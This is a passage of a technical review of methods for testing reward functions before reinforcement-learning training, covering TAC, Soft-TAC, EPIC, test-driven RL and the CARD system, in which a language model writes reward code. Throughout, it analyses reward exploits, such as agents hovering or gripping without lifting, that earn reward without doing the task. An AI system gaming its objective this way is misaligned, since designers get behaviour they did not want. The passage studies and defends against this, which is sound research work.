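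Muslimani and colleagues write in their main text that their own trajectories came from agents partly trained on different reward functions, but in the appendix they write that the agents learned from the task's own measure of success and had their training stopped early. They then drew four trajectories with fewer than 30 steps free of hunger, four with 30 to 59, and four with 60 or more. (The best possible policy averages about 96.) The difference in training matters because an agent trained on a bad reward function may learn to exploit it, for example by staying at the water, while a half-trained agent with the right reward is more likely to fail by wandering about.

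Muslimani and colleagues started all 12 trajectories in the same cell so that shaping would not affect the score. The trajectories also share one layout, with food and water in adjacent corners. That is the easier case in Booth and colleagues' study, so the score could miss a fault that appears only when food and water are in opposite corners.

To test whether 12 trajectories are enough, Muslimani and colleagues computed TAC for 54 reward functions, 31 of them from Booth and colleagues' participants. They used small samples of trajectories and a set of 1,200, repeating each sample size 50 times. They then measured, again with Kendall's tau, how closely the small sample's ranking of the reward functions matched the large set's.

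| Trajectories | Average correlation with the set of 1,200 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.795 | 0.131 |
| 12 | 0.828 | 0.105 |
| 25 | 0.930 | 0.036 |
| 100 | 0.979 | 0.009 |
| 500 | 0.992 | 0.005 |

A correlation of 0.828 is high, but if there are no ties, the small sample still puts about 9% of pairs of reward functions in the opposite order. With 25 trajectories this falls to 3.5%, but a person needs more than 80 pairwise comparisons to sort them, compared with about 30 for 12 trajectories. A sensible approach might be to start with 12 and add more if the leading candidates have similar scores.

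The figure of 12 trajectories comes from one tiny task, and it shows only that a small sample gives roughly the same TAC as a large one, not that TAC predicts how well a trained agent will do. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) tested whether a simpler version of the score predicts agent performance in a realistic racing game, using preferences from an AI model that judged the driving. The score's predictions were comfortably better than guessing only with about 100 or more preferences. A full ranking of 12 trajectories contains 66 pairs, so the gap between 12 trajectories and 100 preferences is smaller than it looks, but a designer working on a complex task will probably need more than 12 trajectories.

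### Choosing between two reward functions

Muslimani and colleagues then tested whether TAC helps people choose between reward functions. They showed 11 practitioners an expert's ranking of the 12 trajectories, with video clips, and asked them to pick which of two reward functions better matched it. Every participant worked under three conditions: seeing only the reward functions, seeing each function's TAC as well, and seeing both along with a plot of where the two rankings differed. The better reward function was the one whose trained agents avoided hunger for longer, averaged over three learning algorithms and a range of settings.

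Without TAC, participants chose the better reward function 65% of the time. More than half did no better than chance, though three of the 11 chose correctly every time. With TAC they were right 93% of the time, and adding the plot raised this to 95%. The average rating for mental workload, on a scale from 1 to 7, fell from 3.19 to 1.96 with TAC and to 1.83 with the plot. Participants also took about half as long with TAC, though the difference was not statistically significant. Most liked the version with the plot best, and two liked the version with only the number least because it did not show which trajectories were out of order.

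The improvement is large, but the study made the task easier than it would be in practice. Muslimani and colleagues ranked the trajectories by the task's own measure of success instead of asking a human expert, and they used the same measure to decide which reward function was better. The ranking was therefore guaranteed to be correct. The study shows that people make good use of a reliable score, but it did not test how reliable the score would be if it were based on a tired or inconsistent person's ranking. The comparison of times also leaves out the time it takes to produce a ranking.

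Most of the choices were between a usable reward function and a hopeless one. In 11 of the 12 pairs, agents trained on the worse function were free of hunger for fewer than two of the 200 steps on average, compared with about 30 to 52 for the better function. In the other pair, the averages were close, at 39 and 31. Participants managed just 65% on such pairs by themselves, which shows how hard it is to judge a reward function by reading it, even when it consists of four numbers. But the study provides little evidence about choosing between two fairly good reward functions. Muslimani and colleagues (2026) later gave practitioners the harder job of tuning the weights for Lunar Lander themselves.

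### Pairs that are too easy

Wang, Ou and colleagues (2026) tested TAC on finer distinctions in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, and TAC did badly. They used two tasks, a grid where the agent must fetch a key and open a door, and a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah. For each task they took the true reward function, a version with potential-based shaping, and two flawed versions with a small or a large bonus for an irrelevant goal. TAC was 1 for all four, even though the large bonus substantially diverted the agent's behaviour. Only a constant or random reward scored lower, at −1.

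The choice of pairs probably explains this. In every pair, the better trajectory came from a fully trained agent and the worse one from a moderately skilled agent. Even a badly flawed reward function can rank such a pair correctly if the fully trained agent's advantage on the real task outweighs the bonus. None of the trajectories came from an agent that had pursued the bonus, so no pair tested for the flaw.

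Wang and colleagues conclude that pairwise comparisons are too coarse and propose a score based on a longer ranking. Their method uses the preferred trajectories to learn how to turn the weaker agent's policy into the stronger one's in stages, producing a series of steadily better policies. It then checks whether the returns rank the whole series correctly. On the key-and-door task, this score was 0.98 for both the true reward and the shaped version, 0.64 with the small bonus, and 0.48 with the large one.

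The new score is more sensitive, but the comparison isn't quite fair to TAC, which can also rank policies by their expected returns and might have separated the reward functions if Wang and colleagues had applied it to the same series. Their method also assumes that the preferred trajectories come from an expert who acts optimally, and it becomes unreliable with few trajectories to learn from. For a designer who already suspects a particular flaw, it is simpler to add a trajectory that exploits it.

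### Distances from a known true reward

Two older measures, EPIC and DARD, compare one reward function directly with another. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). EPIC first converts both reward functions to a standard form that removes any potential-based shaping. It then computes the correlation between their rewards over a sample of transitions, the single steps from one state to the next, and turns this into a distance. Rescaling the rewards or adding a constant doesn't change the correlation, so two reward functions can differ in shaping, scale and an added constant and still be at distance 0. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains that this makes EPIC a pseudometric, because in a true metric only identical things are at distance 0.

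Computing the standard form of EPIC may require a learned reward model to score transitions that could never happen in the task. The model has had no training data for these transitions, so its output may be meaningless. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), which uses knowledge of how the environment behaves to stay close to transitions that can occur.

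Unlike TAC, both measures use the sizes of the rewards as well as their order, so they can detect a change in a crash penalty that doesn't alter the order of any pair. Gleave and colleagues also prove that the EPIC distance gives an upper limit on how much true return an agent can lose by optimising the wrong reward function. To measure the quality of a reward function, both methods need the true reward as a reference, whereas TAC needs only a person's preferences. A designer who has the true reward often doesn't need another, but the two methods are useful in research, where the true reward is known, or for checking a modified reward function against a trusted original.

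Removing the effect of shaping can also be harder in practice than in theory. Wang and colleagues tested STARC, a later generalisation of EPIC and DARD. In theory, the distance between the true reward and its shaped copy should be 0, but STARC gave 0.67 on HalfCheetah. It gave a smaller distance, 0.25, for the version with the small irrelevant bonus.

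## Training a reward function on the orderings themselves

In 2026, Muslimani and colleagues at Sony AI tried two ways of improving a reward function's TAC score. Practitioners adjusted the function's weights by hand while watching the score, and a learning algorithm then fitted the weights to the same orderings. Yu and colleagues computed their orderings from a list of pass-fail tests instead of human comparisons. In all of this work the orderings help make the reward function, so the designer needs other orderings to check it.

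### Tuning eight weights by hand

In Lunar Lander, a lander starts near the top of the screen and must land on a pad quickly and smoothly. Its reward has eight features. Four measure the change from one step to the next in the lander's distance from the pad, its speed, its tilt and the number of its legs touching the ground. The other four record whether the side engine is firing, whether the main engine is firing, whether the lander has crashed and whether it has landed safely.

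Eleven practitioners chose weights for these features. Six of them received TAC feedback as they worked, and the other five saw only the returns their weights gave to the two flights in each pair. One of the paper's authors produced the orderings by watching 148 pairs of video clips and picking the better flight in each. Where both flights failed, the author preferred a quick crash, which saves fuel, to a long hover before an inevitable crash. Muslimani and colleagues then trained agents on each participant's final weights and counted how many of 125 test flights ended on the pad.

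| Feedback | Adjustments made | Final TAC | Flights landing on the pad |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAC | 89 | 0.81 | 99% |
| TAC | 80 | 0.76 | 100% |
| TAC | 19 | 0.75 | 60% |
| TAC | 55 | 0.73 | 17% |
| Returns only | 8 | 0.68 | 0% |
| Returns only | 86 | 0.64 | 99% |
| TAC | 5 | 0.62 | 100% |
| Returns only | 21 | 0.61 | 0% |
| TAC | 16 | 0.42 | 0% |
| Returns only | 54 | 0.41 | 0% |
| Returns only | 79 | 0.24 | 0% |

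The mean success rate was 0.63 with TAC and 0.20 without it. The second figure comes from one person who succeeded almost every time and four who never did. The reported p-value of 0.042 is for a one-sided test, which counts only an improvement as evidence, and a two-sided test would give about 0.08. If one of the four had reached 100%, the one-sided value would have been about 0.2. The study therefore makes it plausible that TAC helps, but doesn't establish by how much. The group with TAC also rated its own experience slightly higher (5.8 against 5.0 on a seven-point scale), and with so few people a real difference in skill could easily fail to reach statistical significance. The evidence on workload is somewhat better. Participants rated it 2.8 on average with TAC and 4.1 without, a difference that would be significant at the usual 0.05 level even in a two-sided test.

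The table also shows that TAC tracks success only loosely. The three participants with the lowest scores all failed, but above 0.6 the success rate ranges from 0 to 100%. The participant with a TAC of 0.73 gave 1,000 for a safe landing and nothing for anything else. Any two failed flights tie under this reward, and TAC penalizes ties lightly. But an agent that has never landed always receives zero, so it learns nothing, and with no weight on distance it may not aim for the pad.

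The participant with the lowest TAC assigned a reward of 5 for every step with the side engine firing, 1 for every step with the main engine firing, 10 for each leg that touches down and 100 for a safe landing. A safe landing on both legs therefore earns 120, not counting the reward for approaching the pad, which a lander also earns by hovering just above it. Without discounting, hovering there for 21 steps with both engines firing earns 126. This reward function would have failed a single constraint that ranked a safe landing above a long hover.

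### A loss built from TAC

Some participants made more than 80 adjustments, which is a good reason to automate the process. The usual algorithms use gradient descent, which calculates how a small change in each weight would affect a loss, then moves the weights to reduce it. TAC does not suit this method because a small change in the weights usually leaves every pair in the same order, so the score does not change and gives the algorithm no direction in which to move the weights.

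Soft-TAC, the loss that Muslimani and colleagues propose, is a smooth version of the score. For each pair, let ΔG be the return of the first trajectory minus that of the second, and let y be 1 if the person prefers the first and −1 if the person prefers the second. Then

loss = 1 − average of y·tanh(α·ΔG)

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, passing through 0 at 0, and α controls how steeply it rises. As α grows, tanh(α·ΔG) approaches 1 for any positive ΔG and −1 for any negative ΔG, so the average approaches TAC if there are no ties.

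To compare Soft-TAC with the usual cross-entropy loss, take α = 1 and call y·ΔG the margin. The margin is positive when the returns put the pair in the right order. The gradient of each loss with respect to the margin has the size

Soft-TAC: 1 − tanh²(margin)

Cross-entropy: 1 / (1 + exp(margin))

| Margin | Soft-TAC gradient | Cross-entropy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.010 | 0.047 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
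| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| −3 | 0.010 | 0.95 |
| −5 | 0.0002 | 0.99 |

Both gradients approach zero when a pair is correctly ordered by a wide margin. On a badly misranked pair, Soft-TAC's gradient also approaches zero, while the cross-entropy gradient approaches its maximum. Soft-TAC's loss is at most 2 for any pair and is already 1.995 at a margin of −3, so improving the margin slightly barely reduces it. Cross-entropy loss has no maximum and keeps growing as the ranking gets worse.

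An example in the paper's appendix has five items with feature values from 0 to 4 and a reward equal to the feature times a single weight w. Four comparisons correctly favour the higher value, and a mislabelled one favours 2 over 4. With Soft-TAC, w rises to about 2.3, by which point the wrong label has almost no influence. With cross-entropy, the wrong label's gradient stays near 1.5 and offsets the other four gradients, which are each 0.3 to 0.4, so w hardly rises.

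But any positive w ranks the five items in the same order, so both losses produce reward functions with the same TAC. The functions differ in the size of w, which matters only when the reward has other terms.

The fading gradient can also leave exploits uncorrected. A pair may be badly misranked because the label is wrong or because the reward function is wrong, and the loss doesn't distinguish between the two. Suppose a reward function gives an exploit trajectory a return 5 points higher than an honest trajectory's. Soft-TAC's gradient on this pair is 0.0002, so training will barely correct the ranking, even though it may be the most important constraint in the set. Cross-entropy would keep adjusting the weights. For orderings that nobody disputes, such as parking above crashing, cross-entropy or a hard constraint seems safer.

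### When some labels are wrong

Muslimani and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, wrong labels do not change which reward function minimizes the Soft-TAC loss. The proof relies on the fact that a pair's loss under one label and its loss under the opposite label always add up to 2. If L is the loss under the correct label and people give the wrong label with probability η, the expected loss is

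(1 − η)·L + η·(2 − L) = 2η + (1 − 2η)·L

When the error rate η is below one half, the loss under noisy labels is lowest where L is lowest, so a reward function that brings L to zero on every pair minimizes the loss under both noisy and clean labels. The error rate may differ from pair to pair, which is realistic because people make more mistakes when two trajectories are close in quality.

The theorem needs three assumptions:

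- On every pair, people give the right answer more often than the wrong one.
- Some available reward function ranks all pairs correctly. Without one, the factor (1 − 2η) gives noisy pairs less weight than clean ones, and this can change which reward function comes out best.
- α goes to infinity. At that limit, Soft-TAC turns back into ordinary TAC, which gradient descent cannot optimize.

The theorem also concerns the expected loss over all possible comparisons, but a designer has only a finite sample of them. In the experiments α was 1, and no Lunar Lander reward function scored above 0.88 on TAC, so each put at least about nine of the 148 pairs in the wrong order. The theorem is better read as a reason to expect some robustness than as a guarantee for any of the trained reward functions.

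### Soft-TAC in four simulators

For Lunar Lander, Muslimani and colleagues fitted the eight weights to the 148 comparisons ten times with each loss, starting from different random weights. Agents trained on the Soft-TAC rewards landed on the pad in 70% of flights, compared with 50% for cross-entropy, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.29). The Soft-TAC rewards did about as well as those from practitioners who had TAC, and better than those from practitioners who did not.

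The task's standard reward function produced a perfect success rate, but its TAC is only 0.62, while the 20 learned reward functions have TACs between 0.80 and 0.88. One likely reason is that many of the expert's preferences concern speed, fuel or the better of two failures, and a reward function can get these wrong while still teaching the agent to land. The ten cross-entropy reward functions have a mean success rate of 0.50 with a standard error of 0.167, which is possible only if agents almost always landed under five of them and almost never under the other five. All ten have TACs between 0.80 and 0.85, so TAC barely distinguishes the five that worked from the five that failed.

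Muslimani and colleagues tested neural networks instead of weighted formulas in Reacher, where a robot arm reaches for a target, and Hopper, where a one-legged robot moves forward. The preferences came from people who had rated whole trajectories, seven for Reacher and six for Hopper. The researchers turned each person's ratings into pairs and trained separate networks for each person.

| Task | Soft-TAC | Cross-entropy | True reward |
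|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander (share of landings on the pad) | 0.70 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Reacher (average return) | −23.3 | −30.6 | −3.5 |
| Hopper (average return) | 1,011 | 991 | 2,540 |

For Lunar Lander, the last column gives the result for the standard reward function. Soft-TAC did better for six of the seven people in Reacher and three of the six in Hopper, but neither difference is statistically significant. Reward functions trained with either loss do much worse than the true reward, so the choice of loss matters less than whatever else the networks failed to learn.

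The clearest gains were in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. For the time trial, the game's built-in drivers produced 56 trajectories, and lap times determined which of any two was better. The algorithm learned only one weight, for progress along the track, and left the rest of the reward function unchanged. Soft-TAC set this weight to about 7 and cross-entropy to about 0.5, compared with the standard 1. Across 552 cars, agents trained with Soft-TAC had an average best lap of 270.7 seconds, against 277.7 for cross-entropy and 276.0 for the standard reward. When Muslimani and colleagues reused the learned reward functions to train agents on a different track, the Soft-TAC agents were still fastest, at 135.9 seconds against 137.4 for cross-entropy and 136.3 for the standard reward.

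The TACs of the two learned rewards were 0.97 and 0.965, a difference of a handful of the 1,429 pairs. The misranked pairs were ones that the formula did not fit with its other weights held fixed, not human mistakes, since lap times supplied the labels. These pairs kept the progress weight low under cross-entropy but had little influence under Soft-TAC. Giving them little influence produced faster cars in this case, but the TACs barely reflected that.

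Muslimani and colleagues also taught agents to race aggressively or timidly, using 118 comparisons to learn the weights for overtaking and collisions. The aggressive agents averaged 24.1 collisions per race and the timid ones 1.0, compared with roughly 4 to 9 under the standard reward. Aggression did not improve their finishing position. The timid reward functions nevertheless have TACs of about −0.27, so they put about 63% of the pairs in the wrong order. Training did not allow negative weights, so the overtaking weight stopped at 0 and could not become a penalty. The terms whose weights were not learned also probably dominated the returns. The larger collision penalty still made the agents more careful.

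### Orderings from pass-fail tests

These reward functions all start from someone's ranking of recorded behaviour, but Yu and colleagues' Test-driven Reinforcement Learning starts from a list of requirements. A pass-fail test takes a whole trajectory and returns 1 if it meets a requirement and 0 otherwise. An indicative test returns a number that measures progress. The aim is to find a policy whose trajectories pass every pass-fail test, even if it isn't the best on any one measure.

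In Walker-Run, for example, a simulated two-legged robot has to run. It passes if its average speed is at least 8 and, at every step, the cosine of its torso angle is at least 0.9 and its torso height is at least 1.2. The indicative tests measure the robot's average speed and separately count the steps at which it is upright enough and the steps at which its torso is high enough.

To decide which of two trajectories is better, the algorithm works through a fixed sequence of questions and stops at the first that separates them:

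1. If both trajectories pass every pass-fail test, they tie.
2. Otherwise, the one that passes more tests is better.
3. If they pass equally many, the algorithm compares them on the test with the lowest past pass rate, then on the next lowest, and so on.
4. If they pass exactly the same tests, it compares their indicative results, beginning with the measure that past trajectories have improved least.
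5. If nothing separates them, they tie.

This is called a lexicographic comparison because it works like alphabetical order, where later letters matter only if the earlier ones are the same. Suppose run A is upright and tall enough but slow, run B passes only the speed test, and run C is upright and fast enough but crouches. A beats B by two tests to one. A and C pass two tests each, so if past runs have failed the speed test most often, C wins.

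The procedure needs no human labels or weights, but the designer still has to choose the thresholds. A tiny difference can also decide the ordering at step 4, where one more upright step outweighs any difference in speed if uprightness comes first. Because the order of the tests depends on past results, the ranking of the same two trajectories can reverse as training continues. This changes the constraints, so the algorithm has to compare the pairs again each time it updates the reward function.

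A small neural network then learns to turn the indicative results of a trajectory into a return. It is trained on the computed orderings using the Bradley-Terry model and a cross-entropy loss, with an extra penalty on large changes in its output. A second network learns a reward for each step so that a trajectory's rewards add up to this return. When Yu and colleagues removed the penalty, or learned the step rewards directly from the orderings, training became unstable. The agent trains on the second network's rewards, so an ordering test should use the sums of those rewards. Errors in them may reverse a pair that the return network ranks correctly.

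### What the convergence theorem assumes

Yu and colleagues back the method with a theorem about how policies improve. Call a trajectory successful if it passes every pass-fail test, and assume some measure of distance between trajectories. The theorem applies to a return function that never gives a trajectory farther from the successful ones a higher return than a nearer one. It considers maximum-entropy learning, which rewards the agent for keeping its behaviour varied as well as for high returns. An update of this kind changes the probability of each trajectory to

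new probability = old probability × exp(return / λ) / Z

where λ controls the strength of the update and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If two trajectories start at 50% each, with returns of 1 and 0 and λ = 1, they end at about 73% and 27%. Since the nearer trajectories have the higher returns, probability shifts towards them, and the policy moves closer to the set of policies that always pass.

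The main text states that the new policy is strictly closer, but the proof in the appendix shows only that it is no farther away. The weaker version is correct, because a return function that gives every trajectory the same return satisfies the theorem's condition, yet updating with it leaves the policy unchanged. The theorem also covers only a single update, so by itself it doesn't guarantee that repeated updates will ever reach a policy that passes.

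A more practical problem is that nobody can check the condition during training, because the successful trajectories are still unknown. The lexicographic comparison is only a guess at which of two trajectories is closer to them, and the one that passes more tests is not necessarily closer. A robot that fails only the speed test may have to relearn its whole way of moving, while one that narrowly fails two tests may need only a small correction.

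### Robots that meet more of the requirements

Yu and colleagues tested the method on the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated robot tasks, and compared it with agents trained on the suite's hand-written rewards. They ran two variants that balance the penalty against the ordering loss differently.

| Task and measure | Target | Hand-written reward | Test-driven, two variants |
|---|---|---|---|
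| Walker-Run, torso height | at least 1.2 | 1.12 | 1.30 and 1.26 |
| Walker-Run, speed | at least 8 | 6.80 | 6.78 and 6.45 |
| Cheetah-Run, speed | at least 10 | 9.44 | 9.56 and 9.88 |
| Quadruped-Run, speed | at least 5 | 3.95 | 4.00 and 4.56 |

The appendix gives the speed targets for the cheetah and the quadruped the other way round. In Walker-Run, the agent trained on the hand-written reward ran with its body too low. That reward multiplies a posture score by a speed score, so the agent can make up for a slight crouch by running faster. The test-driven agents kept their height and ran at a similar or slightly lower speed. No agent reached the speed target in any of the three running tasks, so even the best policies did not achieve the method's stated aim of passing every test.

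Counting passed tests first also favours the requirements that are easiest to meet. When Yu and colleagues tightened the torso requirement in Walker-Run from 0.9 to 0.99, the robot met it, but its average speed fell from 7.34 to 5.55. However, the task is simple to change. When they added a test requiring the torso to reach a height of 1.5 at some point, the robot learned to jump as it ran.

Yu and colleagues built all the tests from quantities that already appear in the hand-written rewards, so someone had already worked out which quantities mattered. They ran no user study like TAC's, so it remains to be shown whether people find good tests easier to write than good rewards. The tests can also be incomplete. A trajectory that passes every test through some trick counts as successful by definition, and the method will train the agent to repeat it.

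### Keeping some orderings back

Good performance on the orderings used for training mainly shows that the fitting worked, whether the reward function was tuned by hand or trained as a network. The practitioner who made 89 adjustments while watching TAC was fitting the weights to those 148 pairs, so the final score of 0.81 probably overstates how good the reward function is. Orderings used to choose a learning rate or to decide when to stop training can't serve as an independent test either. Muslimani and colleagues use TAC in their stopping rule and mention no separate comparisons for it. Their agents' landings and lap times do provide independent evidence, but only after the resource-intensive training that an ordering test is supposed to precede.

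The designer therefore needs held-out orderings, which play no part in fitting or tuning. It is better to hold out whole trajectories, along with every pair that contains them, than to hold out random pairs. In the Reacher data, most people rated 159 trajectories, and each person's ratings yielded about 10,000 pairs, so nearly every trajectory appears in more than a hundred pairs. If A is rated above B and B above C in the training pairs, a held-out pair of A and C tests almost nothing. Setting aside 30 of the 159 trajectories leaves up to 8,256 pairs for training and up to 435 for testing. Up to 3,870 more pairs mix the two groups, and the designer should leave them out of training.

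Even these trajectories show the same sorts of behaviour as the training set, while a trained agent will adopt whatever behaviour earns the highest return. The held-out set should therefore include kinds of exploit that do not occur in training. For example, the best-scoring Lunar Lander reward has a TAC of 0.88, but it adds 0.18 for every step with the main engine firing and about 109 for a safe landing on both legs. Without discounting, a lander that hovers over the pad for about 600 steps with the engine on earns more than one that lands. With the discount factor of 0.99 used in training, endless hovering earns at most 18, so landing earns more. A held-out pair of a very long hover and a safe landing would have revealed this dependence on the discount factor.

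A designer who knows of only a few exploits may not want to keep any of them out of training. The designer can instead fit the reward function several times, leaving out one kind of exploit each time, and check whether it still ranks that kind below honest behaviour. This takes little compute because the agent doesn't have to be retrained. The designer can then train the final version on all the known exploits. If the reward function ranks a kind of exploit correctly only after training on that kind, the designer should expect it to fail on exploits that nobody has found yet.

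The same principle applies to test-driven training, where the designer can hold out some of the tests. Yu and colleagues noticed that their Walker-Run agent was less steady than the one trained on the hand-written reward, with more variation in height, posture and speed. No test measured steadiness, so they suggest adding one, such as a limit on how much the torso height varies. This would probably make the agent steadier, but steadiness could then no longer serve as an independent check.

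Ranking every held-out pair correctly is stronger evidence when there are more pairs. If a reward function ranks 25 independent pairs correctly, its error rate on such pairs could still be as high as about 11%, at the 95% confidence level. With 100 pairs, the limit falls to about 3%. Pairs that share trajectories are not independent, so they provide less assurance than the same number of independent pairs. If the designer changes the reward function in response to a held-out failure, that ordering becomes part of the training data, and the next test needs a new one.

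## Screening reward code written by a language model

A language model can write a reward function in seconds, but training an agent on it takes hours or days. *Eureka* (2023) describes a system that evaluates reward functions by training agents on them. GPT-4 writes a batch of reward functions for a simulated robot task, and the one whose agent does best on a ground-truth measure of success becomes the starting point for the next batch. Eureka's rewards matched or beat human-written ones on every task in one benchmark and on 15 of 20 in another. But with 16 candidates per batch, and an initial batch followed by five more, a single task can require up to 96 training runs.

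An ordering test can reject some candidates before training. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, built a system called CARD that does this.

### How CARD decides whether to train

CARD consists of a language model that writes the code, called the Coder, and an ordinary program that tests it, called the Evaluator.

1. The Coder receives a description of the simulator and a one-line task, such as opening a drawer by its handle. It writes a reward function that returns the total reward and the value of each component. If the code crashes in a short trial, the Coder tries again, up to ten times.
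2. The Evaluator trains an agent on this version without an ordering test, because it has no trajectories to compare yet. It collects 100 trajectories and stores them as successes or failures, depending on whether the robot completed the task.
3. The Coder receives a summary of how the success rate and each reward component changed during training, along with details of the trajectories with the highest and lowest returns. It then revises the code.
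4. The Evaluator applies the revised code to the stored trajectories and checks whether successes score higher than failures. Sun and colleagues call this step Trajectory Preference Evaluation (TPE).
5. If the code passes, the Evaluator trains a new agent, stores its trajectories and sends the Coder another summary. If the code fails, the Evaluator skips training. It tells the Coder what share of the comparisons came out right and shows it a success and a failure.
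6. The Coder revises the code again, and the process continues from step 4 until it reaches a set number of revisions.

Sun and colleagues allowed two revisions in their main experiments. CARD always trains on the original code, runs TPE on the first revision, and returns the second revision without testing it. TPE can therefore save at most one training run per task, which would have taken between half an hour and about four hours.

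### The worst success and the best failure

Formally, a reward function passes TPE if

lowest average reward per step in any success > highest average reward per step in any failure

The published definition discounts the rewards before averaging them, but the averages in Sun and colleagues' log are undiscounted. The condition is equivalent to a constraint set that pairs every success with every failure. With 40 successes and 60 failures, there are 2,400 constraints, and one unusual trajectory can violate the condition. CARD therefore accepts a reward function if more than 80% of the comparisons are correct. Without ties, this corresponds to a TAC above 0.6.

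The looser rule can accept code with a serious fault. Suppose 10 of the 60 failures show the same exploit, and the revised code scores all 10 above every success. Only 400 of the 2,400 comparisons are wrong, so the code passes with 83% correct, even though the highest-scoring behaviour in the store is an exploit. The strict condition would reject this code. A designer who wants some tolerance could also check whether any failure outscores most of the successes.

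The orderings need no human labels because the simulator already has a success flag, which shows whether the robot has completed the task. TPE needs no ground-truth reward, as Sun and colleagues say, but the flag is a ground truth that somebody had to program. The flag produces no comparisons if every stored trajectory succeeds or every one fails, so TPE can't help with a task the first agent never completes.

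A success flag doesn't distinguish a careful success from a clumsy one either. For one of the object-moving tasks in ManiSkill2, a collection of simulated robot tasks, success means the object is within 2.5 cm of its goal and the robot is still, no matter how roughly the robot moved the object. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues report lower success rates than Eureka's on some tasks and present the quality of alignment, rather than raw success, as their main contribution.

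### Results on 12 robot tasks

Sun and colleagues tested CARD on six tasks from ManiSkill2 and six from Meta-World, another collection of simulated robot tasks. The tasks included lifting a cube, turning on a faucet, unlocking a door and sweeping a puck into a hole. CARD's agents did better than agents trained on expert-written rewards on three of the 12 tasks and about as well on seven. They matched or beat agents trained with Eureka on all 12.

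CARD used about 14,000 tokens per task, while Eureka used about 663,000, or 47 times as many. (Tokens are the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and they determine the cost of using it.) TPE has little to do with this difference. Eureka queries the language model 96 times and CARD three times, which alone accounts for a factor of 32. TPE instead saves training runs, though Sun and colleagues don't report how many revisions it rejected.

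Sun and colleagues tested whether the feedback from TPE is useful. On three Meta-World tasks, they removed the training summaries, the trajectory details or the feedback on misranked pairs, one at a time. CARD did best when none of these was removed. This suggests that the Coder writes better code when its feedback identifies the pairs in the wrong order, but it doesn't show that TPE rejects the right code. To show that, they would have had to train agents on the rejected revisions too and see how many succeeded.

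In Door Unlock, one of the three tasks, a robot arm has to turn a lock. The Coder's first revision added a reward for rotation and changed the weights, but this didn't improve the success rate. After feedback that successes should score higher than failures, the Coder added a large reward for completing the task, refined the existing reward for gripping, and removed the reward for rotation. The success rate then rose sharply. The improvement fits the feedback well, although a designer could also have asked for a reward for completing the task at the start.

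A third revision significantly improved performance on Door Unlock and on sweeping the puck, but considerably reduced it on Turn Faucet and on a handle-pressing task. CARD returns the latest version of the reward code rather than the best, so if the final revision is bad, CARD still returns it.

### Average reward and the incentive to hover

Sun and colleagues compare average rewards rather than returns because many episodes end as soon as the robot completes the task. Successes are then shorter than failures, and a failure can collect more reward by lasting longer. But the learning algorithm maximizes return, so when this happens, the agent has an incentive to fail in the same way.

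Suppose a robot completes a task in 50 steps with an average reward of 0.8, while another hovers near the object for 200 steps with an average of 0.5. The success passes TPE because 0.8 is more than 0.5. Its undiscounted return, however, is only 40, compared with 100 for the failure. The table shows how the returns change with the discount factors that Sun and colleagues used in training, if each robot's reward is the same at every step. (As in their definition of return, the first reward is undiscounted.)

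| Discount factor | Used for | Return of success | Return of failure | Success > failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | – | 40 | 100 | fails |
| 0.99 | Meta-World | 31.6 | 43.3 | fails |
| 0.95 | four ManiSkill2 tasks | 14.8 | 10.0 | passes |
| 0.85 | Lift Cube and Pick Cube | 5.3 | 3.3 | passes |

With the Meta-World setting, this reward function would pass TPE, but a robot trained on it could still learn to hover. Without discounting, a one-off bonus of more than 60 for completing the task would correct the ranking. But the robot could then earn 75 more reward by hovering for 150 steps before completing the task than by completing it at once. The constraint set should therefore also rank a quick success above a slow one.

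CARD's log for Lift Cube, where the robot must lift a cube by 0.2 metres, contains an example of this behaviour. The Coder's original code gave 0.5 for every step the robot gripped the cube and 1 for every step the cube was at the target height. The agent learned to grip the cube but not to lift it, and its best trajectory had a return of 95 over 200 steps.

If lifting the cube ends the episode, the code rewards holding on to the cube without lifting it. A robot that gripped the cube from the start and lifted it at step 104 would earn at most 53, or 0.51 per step. The robot that held on averaged 0.48 per step, so TPE would rank the robot that lifted the cube higher, as intended. Even with the discount factor of 0.85, holding on is worth up to 3.3, compared with about 2.9 for gripping at once and lifting at step 10.

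Averaging can also make TPE reject a good reward function. A reward of −1 per step encourages the robot to finish quickly if success ends the episode. A 50-step success has a return of −50 and a 200-step failure has a return of −200, so the success correctly ranks higher. But both average −1 per step, so every comparison is a tie and the reward function fails.

### Do episodes end on success?

If all episodes have the same length, the average reward and the undiscounted return give the same ranking. Whether averaging causes problems therefore depends on whether success ends the episode, which users of these benchmarks can choose.

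The Farama Foundation's *Evaluation* describes a procedure for Meta-World that gives the robot up to 500 steps and stops at the first success. The ready-made evaluation functions are designed for use with a component, added by the user, that ends episodes on success. The current version of ManiSkill has a switch for ending episodes on success, and ManiSkill's *Setup* recommends letting them continue during evaluation. ManiSkill also records separately whether the robot succeeded at any point and whether it was still succeeding at the end. A robot that lifts a cube and then drops it could count as a success by one measure and a failure by the other, so changing the measure would reverse its place in the ordering. In Sun and colleagues' Lift Cube log, the trajectory labelled as a success stops after 104 steps and the failures run for 200, so episodes there seem to end on success.

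The documentation for imitation, a software library for learning from demonstrations and preferences, warns against episodes of variable length because the rule for ending them reveals information about the task. In MountainCar, a standard test task, the episode ends when a car reaches the top of a hill, so any constant negative reward encourages the car to get there quickly. In CartPole, the episode ends when a pole falls over, so any constant positive reward encourages the agent to keep it upright. A learned reward needs only the right sign to solve either task. By default, the library blocks training with several reward-learning methods on tasks like these.

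Fixed-length episodes would also suit an ordering test. The designer could let each recording continue after the robot succeeds and compare returns directly, using the training discount factor. The reward function would then have to give the robot at least as much reward for keeping the cube at the target height as for just holding it.

### A success that never lifted the cube
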